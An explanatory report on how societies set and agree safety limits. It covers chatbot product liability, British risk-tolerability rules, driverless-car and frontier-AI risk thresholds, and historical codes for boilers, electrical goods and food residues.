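For AI, these lawsuits raise the question of whether software is a product. American courts have traditionally separated a product from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. The appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

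Later courts have reached different results. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants could safely await trial at home was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2023 a federal judge in California looked separately at social media features such as parental controls and age checks, rather than deciding whether social media as a whole was a product.

A federal judge in Florida applied similar reasoning to a companion chatbot in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as the alleged failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the app. The judge also declined to hold,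 at that stage, that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech.

The decision shows that a court can examine a chatbot's safety without judging every opinion it expresses. However, the court ruled before any trial, and its decision does not bind other courts. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Design and content are also harder to separate in a chatbot than in a lawnmower, because the way a company trains a chatbot shapes what it tells users.

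### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

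Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can also remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software under its control, including defects caused by a missing safety update.

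The directive covers death and personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". Ordinary distress does not qualify, but a diagnosed depressive illness could. Since the standard is medical, people can seek compensation for psychological injury without first agreeing on what a healthy relationship with a chatbot looks like. The protection is still weaker than the wording suggests, because the user has to show that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness, and depression often has several causes at once.

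The directive makes such cases somewhat easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, although the company may try to prove otherwise. In especially complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that a defect likely caused the damage. A mandatory safety code for AI would therefore help inspectors and also injured people who go to court. A company that followed a voluntary standard could still be liable if its product was not as safe as people were entitled to expect.

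The directive still distinguishes products from information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's recitals also exclude information from its scope. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the company may argue that the answer was only information, like the column. The injured person can reply that the software that produced the answer is now a product and failed to work safely.

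## How the acceptable level of risk is set

No detector is perfect, so a standard for the warehouse robot's person detector would have to state how often it may miss somebody. The manufacturer, the warehouse owner and the staff all want the robot to be safe, but that general agreement does not determine the figure.

They also have to decide whom the figure should cover and who pays to meet it. If it is an average over the whole staff, the few people who kneel in the aisles to repair shelves could face a much higher risk. A better detector costs more, and the owner may recover the money through higher prices or lower wages.

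Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that regulators start from three basic criteria, each with a drawback (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001). An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, so nobody may face a risk above a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. Such limits are often based on unrealistic worst cases, which makes them expensive to meet. A utility criterion compares the benefits of a precaution with its cost, but sets no limit on the risk to any one person. A technology criterion requires the best available controls, which could mean a furniture factory has to be as clean as one that makes medicines.

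### The British limits

HSE combines all three in a framework called the tolerability of risk. For risks of death, it uses these guidelines:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable, apart from exceptional cases such as emergency rescue |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
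| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, though reasonably practicable precautions are still a duty |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because it covers people on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". The upper limits seldom decide a case, because HSE set them with the hardest activities to control in mind and most industries do far better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work.

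The duty in the middle row matters more. Its meaning comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate. Spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a formula. An employer may refuse a precaution if:

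cost / benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no fixed rule for the factor, but as a rule of thumb its inspectors of nuclear sites start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In most workplaces, nobody does this calculation. Inspectors instead check whether the employer follows good practice, which HSE works out with employers, trade unions and other interested groups.

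Accidents that could kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE proposes that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure is based on a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where government ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. The limit therefore rests on a political judgement about one place. HSE acknowledges that such boundaries reflect the values of the people who negotiate them, and that one society may tolerate what another will not.

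### Putting a price on a prevented death

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no upper limit and no disproportion factor. It recommends a precaution if the benefit is greater than the cost. For a risk of death, the benefit is:

people at risk × years × reduction in yearly risk × value of a prevented death

The value of a prevented death comes from what people would pay for a slightly lower risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent about one death, without anyone having to put a price on a particular person. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends more use of such values because resources are limited, and consistent figures help officials spend more on the precautions that do more good.

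The resulting sums can still be surprisingly small. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is valued at £9,283, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not recommend spending £10,000 on it. With a disproportion factor of 10, HSE might expect the company to spend up to about £93,000.

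Countries also assign very different monetary values to preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, including lost output and other financial costs. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the value for the same year is $14.2 million. Differences in method and income probably explain much of the gap, but two countries that agreed to use cost-benefit analysis for a shared code could still disagree about which precautions it requires.

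U.S. officials have argued openly about the moral values behind the figure placed on preventing a death. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued preventing a child's death twice as highly as preventing an adult's. According to the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Consumer Agency Doubles Values for Reducing Children’s Risks*, the agency relied partly on the moral reason that society gives priority to children's safety. Commissioner Richard Trumka told industry opponents that "your values are not my values" in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*.

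The agency withdrew the guidance in February 2026, giving several reasons in the Federal Register (2026). The evidence came from only four surveys, which covered groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando and asked about illness rather than dangerous products. The guidance would also have halved the value assigned to a person's life on their eighteenth birthday. The agency added that it could still give priority to children, but should do so openly instead of adjusting the calculation. That is good advice for the drafters of an AI code, although using a single value for every age is also a moral choice.

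### Acting before the evidence is in

The British framework and cost-benefit analysis both work best with a reasonable estimate of the probability of harm. For a new technology there may not be one. The precautionary principle tells regulators not to wait for proof before they act against a serious danger, but it has no agreed formula. HSE applies it by constructing credible scenarios, which range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. If a chemical is suspected of causing cancer, for instance, HSE can assume that it does and require strict controls. One way to write this as a rule is to forbid an activity if:

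highest credible risk > upper limit

Almost anything looks dangerous in a bad enough scenario, so people end up arguing about which scenarios are credible. Precaution can also create new risks. HSE warns that a ban on one solvent may lead factories to use a more hazardous one. And people can disagree for decades about how much evidence is enough, as the United States and the EU have over hormone-treated beef.

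### One warehouse, three verdicts

Suppose that 500 people work in a warehouse whose owner plans to use mobile robots for ten years. The example is invented, but the limits, the disproportion factor of 3 and the value of a prevented death are HSE's. Tests suggest that the robots expose each worker to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death a year, mostly because dust or boxes can block a camera. Fitting every robot with a second camera would remove this risk and cost £200,000. Both cameras would use the same software, and nobody has tested whether it recognises people who are crouching.

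Without the extra cameras, the expected number of deaths over ten years is 500 × 10 × 1/100,000, or 0.05. Preventing them is worth 0.05 × £2,264,000, or £113,200.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | The cameras cost £200,000 and bring a benefit of £113,200 | Use the robots as they are |
| British tolerability framework | The risk is in the tolerable range; the cost is 1.8 times the benefit, which is less than 3 | Fit the second cameras, then use the robots |
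| Precaution | If the software misses everyone who crouches, the risk might be 1 in 500 a year, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 | Keep robots and people apart until someone has tested the software |

In practice, regulators mix these rules. HSE becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, so a British inspector who knew about the missing tests might also want the robots kept apart from people. A cost-benefit analyst who used the American value would favour the cameras, because preventing 0.05 deaths would then be worth $710,000.

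A few weeks of testing could settle the argument about crouching. If the software recognised people in every posture, supporters of precaution would have much less reason to object. But no test can show whether an owner should spend £200,000 on a benefit worth £113,200, because that depends on how much more an employer owes to workers than a simple comparison of costs and benefits requires.

### Driverless cars on the freeway

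Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to its own analyses.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV still called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places where people were working on the road.

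The company's analyses and the DMV's order can both be right, because they concern different people and different roads. An overall crash rate averages all of Waymo's driving, most of which was probably on city streets, because the company only began offering freeway rides in 2025. That average can be low because the cars do well at ordinary junctions, even if they put road workers behind cones at risk.

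The absence of injuries in the construction zones is also weak evidence. Suppose Waymo's cars had entered ten closed zones (an invented figure) without hurting anyone. By a common statistical standard, that record would still be consistent with a one-in-four chance of injury each time.

Someone who wants to minimise total injuries could reasonably object to the ban. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may travel with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, more people will be hurt. An equity criterion favours the ban, because the road workers bear a risk for the sake of someone else's taxi ride. HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects a similar concern about imposed risks.

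A more ordinary idea of safety is also that a driver must be able to do certain things every time, such as keep out of a closed lane. British inspectors treat machine guards the same way. If good practice requires a guard, it has to be in place however briefly the machine runs, and the employer can't justify a missing guard by arguing that the overall accident rate is low. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban follows this idea. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

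The DMV had reason to be cautious about the company's assurances. After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars, but the cars made the same kind of mistake again in November.

People also disagree about what to count. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, yet accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road. The rate is the right measure for a passenger comparing taxis, but a resident who never uses one may care more about the total. Residents of Phoenix, where Waymo tested its cars early on, also complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the trial.

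The DMV's decision was reasonable because it was narrow. Waymo can still operate on city streets, where its record is best established, and can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. A safety code for driverless cars could make the same distinction by requiring cars to have a low overall injury rate and, separately, to pass tests of particular hazards such as closed lanes. Companies then couldn't use a good average to excuse a failure that endangers one group of people.

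### Who sets the limit for advanced AI models

Regulators can count injuries per mile because cars drive a great many miles. They have no comparable record for the worst harms that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, might cause. For these models the EU relies on the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that such models could cause.

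For each of the main risks, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. Before putting the model on the market, the company must give its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

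The code does not give a figure for acceptable risk, and it lets companies express their own estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, point out that companies choose the level of risk they will accept but must do so in advance. This makes it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a launch, but two companies with equally capable models can still choose different limits. The code is one way to comply with legal duties that the Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

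The companies' own frameworks also mostly set the acceptable level of risk in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards meet this standard, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, but the reviewers still judge whether the protections are "sufficient".

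Some of these frameworks include numbers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. HSE's limit for industrial disasters also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, while OpenAI's figure covers only severity. Elon Musk's company xAI went a little further than OpenAI in August 2025, when it set a limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model may answer restricted questions. This rule can be tested, but it measures how the model responds and can't be used to work out the chance of a death.

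The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the EU code, treats setting a risk tolerance as a separate task. Capability thresholds set that tolerance only in part. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies typically compare a model's test results with a threshold and do not estimate the actual risk. Safety engineers call a dangerous capability a hazard, and the risk also depends on how many people would misuse it and how often the safeguards would fail.

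HSE warns that numerical risk estimates can mislead when the data are poor, and a company could produce a reassuring estimate by choosing convenient assumptions. But without any stated probability, outsiders can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "sufficiently". A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish a range of probability estimates, the assumptions behind it and the highest probability they would accept, so that reviewers could dispute each part.

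OpenAI had to apply its thresholds under uncertainty in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Before it had a final answer, it tightened security and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. These precautions did not require a numerical risk level. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The changes it announced were stricter, but a company that writes its own limits can also loosen them.

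### Safety as a contested value

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that people disagree about more than where to put a threshold, because "safety" is itself vague and people who use the word may want different things. Their main example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded it with arrest photographs and searched for members of Congress. The software wrongly matched some of them, and 40% of those it misidentified were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the police could not safely use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software to accept weaker matches than the company recommended for such a serious purpose.

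Dobbe and colleagues think changing the software's setting would not have ended this argument. Amazon judged the software by whether it worked as its customers had agreed, while the ACLU looked at what could happen to people who had made no such agreement. Other critics think face recognition is so harmful to society that hardly anyone should use it, however accurate it becomes.

The philosopher Ruth Chang describes hard choices as ones in which neither option is better overall, yet the two are too different to count as equal. More measurement will not settle such a choice, so the people making it have to decide what they stand for. Dobbe and colleagues draw on her account to conclude that numerical thresholds alone cannot resolve hard choices. They want developers to give affected people ways to object while a system is being designed, trained and used.

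Researchers also differ over which dangers deserve attention. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and found the same division between present harms and future risks that Stix and Maas describe. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, research that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with such shared problems. But the comparison relied on titles and abstracts, and two groups that study the same problem may still want different limits.

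Supporters of a safety code can reply that disagreeing about a threshold is narrower than disagreeing about goals. A dinner guest who refuses all meat and one who has a duty to share lamb cannot meet halfway. The members of a committee deciding how hard a robot may press on someone's chest all agree that a crushed chest is bad. If they have to choose between 80 and 140 newtons, they can choose 110 and change the limit when better data arrive.

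Britain's procedure for limiting workers' exposure to dangerous substances, as HSE described it in 2001, shows how this can work. One committee examined the scientific evidence and looked for an exposure level with minimal risk to health. If it could not find one, or if industry could not reasonably achieve it, a second committee weighed the danger against the cost of reducing it. Employers and employees had representatives on both committees. HSE then published the proposed limit and its reasons for public comment. Employers and employees could negotiate a limit on dust in the air without agreeing on what employers owe their staff.

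The reply is persuasive for physical injury, where people broadly agree on what they want to prevent. It is weaker for face recognition, because the ACLU's complaint was about discrimination and police power, which a health and safety code leaves to other laws. Choosing a number can also involve disagreements about ends. The American officials who argued over the value of a child's life all wanted fewer children to die, but they disagreed about whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's.

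## Boilers, electrical goods and food: how earlier safety codes won agreement

People with opposed interests have agreed on safety limits before, sometimes across borders. American states and companies adopted a common code for steam boilers. Certification bodies in more than 50 countries accept one another's safety tests of electrical goods. Members of a UN food commission have agreed on thousands of limits for chemicals in food, but they split almost evenly over drugs that make farm animals grow faster.

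### Steam boilers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water under pressure. If the shell gives way, much of the water turns to steam almost at once and the vessel bursts. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that an insurer counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a safety engineer for the state of California, puts the toll in the early 1900s at 400 to 500 deaths a year.

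Boiler explosions endangered more people than the workers who tended the fire. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper from about 1916, mentions exploded boilers that travelled half a mile or more. An explosion could kill the neighbours and ruin the owner, so people who disagreed about wages and unions had a common interest in preventing one.

On 10 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager at Hartford, the leading boiler insurer, who blamed a defect "impossible to discover". Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, a five-man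 state board published its rules the following year.

Other states then wrote their own codes. Ohio did so after an explosion at a Canton metal works in 1910, which Farm Collector says killed at least 15 people. A boiler that was legal in one state could now be illegal in the next, and Cook notes that complying with every code was difficult and expensive for manufacturers.

In 1911, Edward Meier, who headed a boiler company and was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), proposed a single boiler code. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it. ASME says manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages.

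The committee did not persuade everyone. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes manufacturers who opposed limits on pressure and railway managers who wanted different inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

One of the central measurements was a ratio called the factor of safety. An engineer calculates the pressure at which a boiler would burst, based on the strength of its plates and joints, and divides by the factor:

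permitted pressure = calculated bursting pressure / factor of safety

With a factor of 5, a boiler that would burst at 500 pounds per square inch may run at no more than 100. States could also use the factor to deal with hidden defects. Many older boilers had lap seams, where the edges of the plates overlapped, and inspectors could not see the cracks that formed there. A state could lower the pressure allowed in these boilers by raising the factor, without anyone having to find a crack.

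In Cook's figures for 1921, eight states and the city of Detroit all used a safety factor of 5 for new boilers but disagreed about old ones. For a lap-seam boiler more than 20 years old, the factor was 4.5 in Ohio, 5.5 in California and 6 in Massachusetts. If such a boiler had a calculated bursting pressure of 500 pounds per square inch, it could run at 111 in Ohio but only 83 in Massachusetts. Ohio allowed it a higher pressure than a new boiler of the same calculated strength, presumably because a stricter rule would have forced owners to replace boilers they had already paid for.

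California adopted the ASME code for new boilers from January 1917. The San Francisco committee that helped draft the state's rules included a boiler manufacturer, an insurer, Standard Oil and two trade unions. Cook reports only one objection to the ASME code, from western manufacturers who feared that eastern companies would dominate the market. In the three years after adoption, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers than in the previous ten years, at 30% lower cost.

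Insurers gave owners another reason to comply. Fitch estimated that insurers spent about half their premium income on inspections, and thought this worthwhile because inspected boilers led to smaller losses. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects and judged about 184,000 of them dangerous. California exempted boilers from state inspection if an insurance company inspected them.

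Boilers became much safer. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 deaths from boiler and pressure vessel accidents in North America in the ten years to about 2001. That is fewer than 13 a year, or about 3% of the annual American toll in the early 1900s, even though the population was several times larger.

These figures are almost a century apart, and other things changed in that time besides the code. Fitch expected casualties to fall anyway, partly because new compensation laws made employers pay for injuries, and thought electricity would probably replace some steam power. American insurers had also been inspecting boilers since 1866. The code probably helped, since human error rather than bad construction had become the main cause of accidents, but the figures cannot show how much.

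Agreement also had limits. California's first rules exempted railways, farms and the federal government. In 1919, chief inspectors from several jurisdictions formed a national board, and its founder summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Most states and Canadian provinces eventually put the ASME code into law. But 100 years after the Brockton explosion, the National Board Bulletin (2005) was still urging South Carolina to pass a boiler law.

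### Electrical goods

A faulty kettle can electrocute someone in any country, but voltages, plugs and wiring differ. Committees of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international safety standards for electrical products. One common test uses a jointed metal finger, 12 millimetres thick and 80 millimetres long. If the finger can touch a dangerous live part through an opening, the product fails.

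Even with a shared standard, a manufacturer might have to pay for the same test in every country. The IEC's certification system, IECEE, runs the CB scheme to avoid this. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the scheme as a multilateral agreement between countries and certification organisations. TÜV Rheinland's *CB Certificate* says that more than 50 countries take part, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. If 50 countries had to recognise one another's tests through a separate agreement between each pair, they would need 1,225 agreements.

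Suppose a company in Thailand wants to sell a kettle in Germany and Canada. A laboratory in the scheme tests the kettle against the IEC standard. Canadian sockets supply 120 volts and German ones 230, so the laboratory also runs any extra tests the two countries require. A certification body then issues a certificate and a test report. The company takes these to certification bodies in Germany and Canada, which can approve the kettle without repeating the tests.

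The extra requirements are called national differences. A country that has not fully adopted an IEC standard must declare where its own rules depart from it, and the scheme's secretariat publishes the list. Countries can therefore disagree and still use the scheme, because each can keep its own rule without persuading the others to adopt it, as long as it declares the rule in advance so that laboratories abroad can test for it. The manufacturer then usually needs an extra test, but it doesn't risk having a shipment stopped at the border because of an undeclared rule.

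The method works only for fairly small differences. IECEE considers it essential that national standards be "reasonably harmonized" with the international ones. If a country banned electric kettles, listing the ban as a national difference would not help a kettle manufacturer. BSI, a British certification company, says that even members such as Australia, Germany and South Africa can have additional requirements.

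Countries also need a reason to trust foreign laboratories. IECEE (2019) bases this trust on peer assessment, in which members check the competence of one another's laboratories and certifiers. These checks matter because certification bodies are usually for-profit companies, as IECEE acknowledges in *Testing laboratories*, and they earn their fees from manufacturers who want their products to pass.

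*IECEE CB Scheme*, a page by the American manufacturers' association NEMA, explains that a certification body may issue and accept certificates only for the IEC standards under which the scheme has recognised it. The scheme makes it cheaper to prove that a product complies, but any safety benefit comes mainly from the standards and from each country's enforcement.

### Food and the Codex Alimentarius

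The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to protect consumers' health and ensure fair trade in food. Its standards cover contaminants, additives, hygiene and much else. Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) point out in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* that well over a hundred countries take part and adopt dozens of food safety standards each year by consensus.

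Many of these standards are numerical limits. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides at one meeting. They also set a limit for melamine in liquid infant formula, four years after the poisoned milk scandal in China.

For drugs given to farm animals, independent experts first estimate how much of the drug a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. For ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, their figure was 1 microgram (a millionth of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. A person weighing 60 kilograms could therefore consume 60 micrograms a day. The commission then sets a limit for each kind of meat. UN News (2012) gives the limits per kilogram as 10 micrograms in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate 300 grams of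 muscle, 100 grams of liver and 50 grams of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would consume:

(0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.05 × 90) = 11.5 micrograms

This is about a fifth of the acceptable amount. The calculation is simple, but it depends on the experts' estimate of a safe dose.

Codex standards are voluntary, but trade law gives governments a strong reason to follow them. In 1995, the new World Trade Organization (WTO) began to apply an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries explains that countries that follow the international standards are presumed to comply with the agreement. Manufacturers who follow harmonised European standards benefit from a similar presumption. A government may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification or a risk assessment, but a WTO representative told the Codex Alimentarius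 Commission that it might have to justify them if another country challenged them.

Codex limits can therefore help exporters as well as consumers. They also made the commission's decisions more contentious, because a country that lost a vote might later have to defend its own law in a trade dispute.

### The votes on hormones and ractopamine

Cattle farmers in some countries use growth hormones to produce more beef from the same feed. European countries banned the practice in the 1980s, and the ban also covers imported meat. In 1991, the Codex commission voted against setting limits for four hormones, although its scientific advisers had judged them safe under specified conditions, according to Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards*.

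The Codex Alimentarius Commission took up the question again in July 1995. European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year, but lost a vote to adjourn, 28 to 31. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and members adopted limits for the hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The Commission's report of the meeting records that the European Community's observer objected to the secrecy and said the vote cast doubt on the value of Codex standards.

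The adjournment vote was not secret, and countries did not divide neatly by religion or political system. The United States, China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia all voted to go ahead, as did large meat exporters such as Australia, Brazil, Canada and New Zealand. India, Iraq and Russia voted with the Europeans to adjourn. Commercial interests probably explain more of the split than moral traditions do.

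The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO in 1996. A panel found that the ban broke the agreement in three ways. In 1998, the WTO's appeal body reversed two of those findings but confirmed that the ban had to be based on a risk assessment, as the University of Reading explains. Countries therefore did not have to follow a Codex standard, but they had to produce evidence if they wanted to be stricter.

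Europe kept its ban. antidumping.vn's *WTO Appeals body rejects claim that EU hormones ban breaks WTO rules* reports that the WTO let the United States and Canada impose 100% duties on European exports worth US$116.8 million and CAN$11.3 million. In 2003, the EU passed a new directive based on a risk assessment that found substantial evidence against one of the six hormones, oestradiol. The United States and the EU settled in 2009, with Europe agreeing to import more beef from untreated cattle. The sanctions and rulings led the EU to produce more evidence but not to lift the ban.

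The July 2012 vote on limits for ractopamine was even closer, and this time the EU asked for a secret ballot. The commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The US delegation welcomed the result but said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus. The EU responded, in *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (3tres3, 2012), that standards must be universally accepted if they are to apply universally.

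In 2023, Codex members voted 88 to 49 to adopt limits for zilpaterol, a similar drug. China said that holding a vote was a failure of Codex, and the EU said it would still refuse meat from treated animals, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

### Disagreements about evidence and about values

Each side in these disputes accused the other of bad faith. American officials said politics was overriding science. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, argued that the EU had first opposed the ractopamine limits because its own law banned such drugs, and only later looked for a scientific reason.

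The scientific objection was still serious. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the safe dose of ractopamine and concluded that a study of the drug's effects on the human heart and circulation could not support it. A committee of the European Medicines Agency agreed. *Ractopamine* (2012), a note by the Council of the European Union, gives two reasons for Europe's opposition: doubts about safety, and opposition to using veterinary drugs to promote growth. A better study could in principle settle the doubts about safety, but it would not remove the objection to growth promotion.

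The zilpaterol case shows how much the second reason mattered. In 2012, before the international experts had assessed the drug, the EU and others argued that an assessment would waste time because the EU would block consensus anyway. The EU's position did not depend on what the assessment found, so its disagreement was not mainly about safety.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
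|---|---|---|
| Do residues below the limit harm people? | Evidence | Better studies of people and animals |
| How much scientific doubt justifies a ban? | Values | A decision about how cautious to be |
| Should farmers give healthy animals drugs just to make them grow? | Values | A political decision |
| Should animal welfare or consumers' wishes affect a food standard? | Values | An agreement on what the commission may consider |
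| Is a majority of two votes enough for a world standard? | Values | An agreed voting rule |

The American position also depended on a value judgement. In a separate dispute over a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, the United States said animal health and welfare were outside the commission's mandate. Excluding them is a reasonable way to keep a safety code short, but people who care about animals do not have to see that choice as neutral.

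The commission might have avoided some of this conflict by borrowing from the electrical scheme. Countries could have agreed on how to measure the residue and published their different limits, including limits of zero, so that exporters knew what each market required. This approach was harder to accept because, under trade law, a single international limit gave meat exporters a way to challenge stricter countries.

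### What the successes have in common

The successful codes had four main advantages: people could see the injuries, engineers or scientists knew the cause, tests were cheap compared with the product or shipment, and somebody with money at stake demanded compliance. The table compares the three cases and AI in December 2026 on each of these points.

| Condition | Boilers | Electrical goods | Chemicals in food | AI |
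|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible injury | Deaths and wrecked factories | Shocks and fires | Clear for melamine; not for hormone residues | Clear for vehicles and robots; often disputed for chatbots |
| Known cause | Too much pressure for the shell | Live parts and overheating | Often known from the dose; disputed for some drugs | Often known for machines; harder to establish for conversations |
| Cheap test | Calculation and inspection | Standard laboratory tests | Laboratory analysis of samples | Available for contact force; much less reliable for general-purpose models |
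| Pressure to comply | Insurers and states | Regulators, retailers and buyers | Importing countries | Some regulators and business customers; uneven elsewhere |

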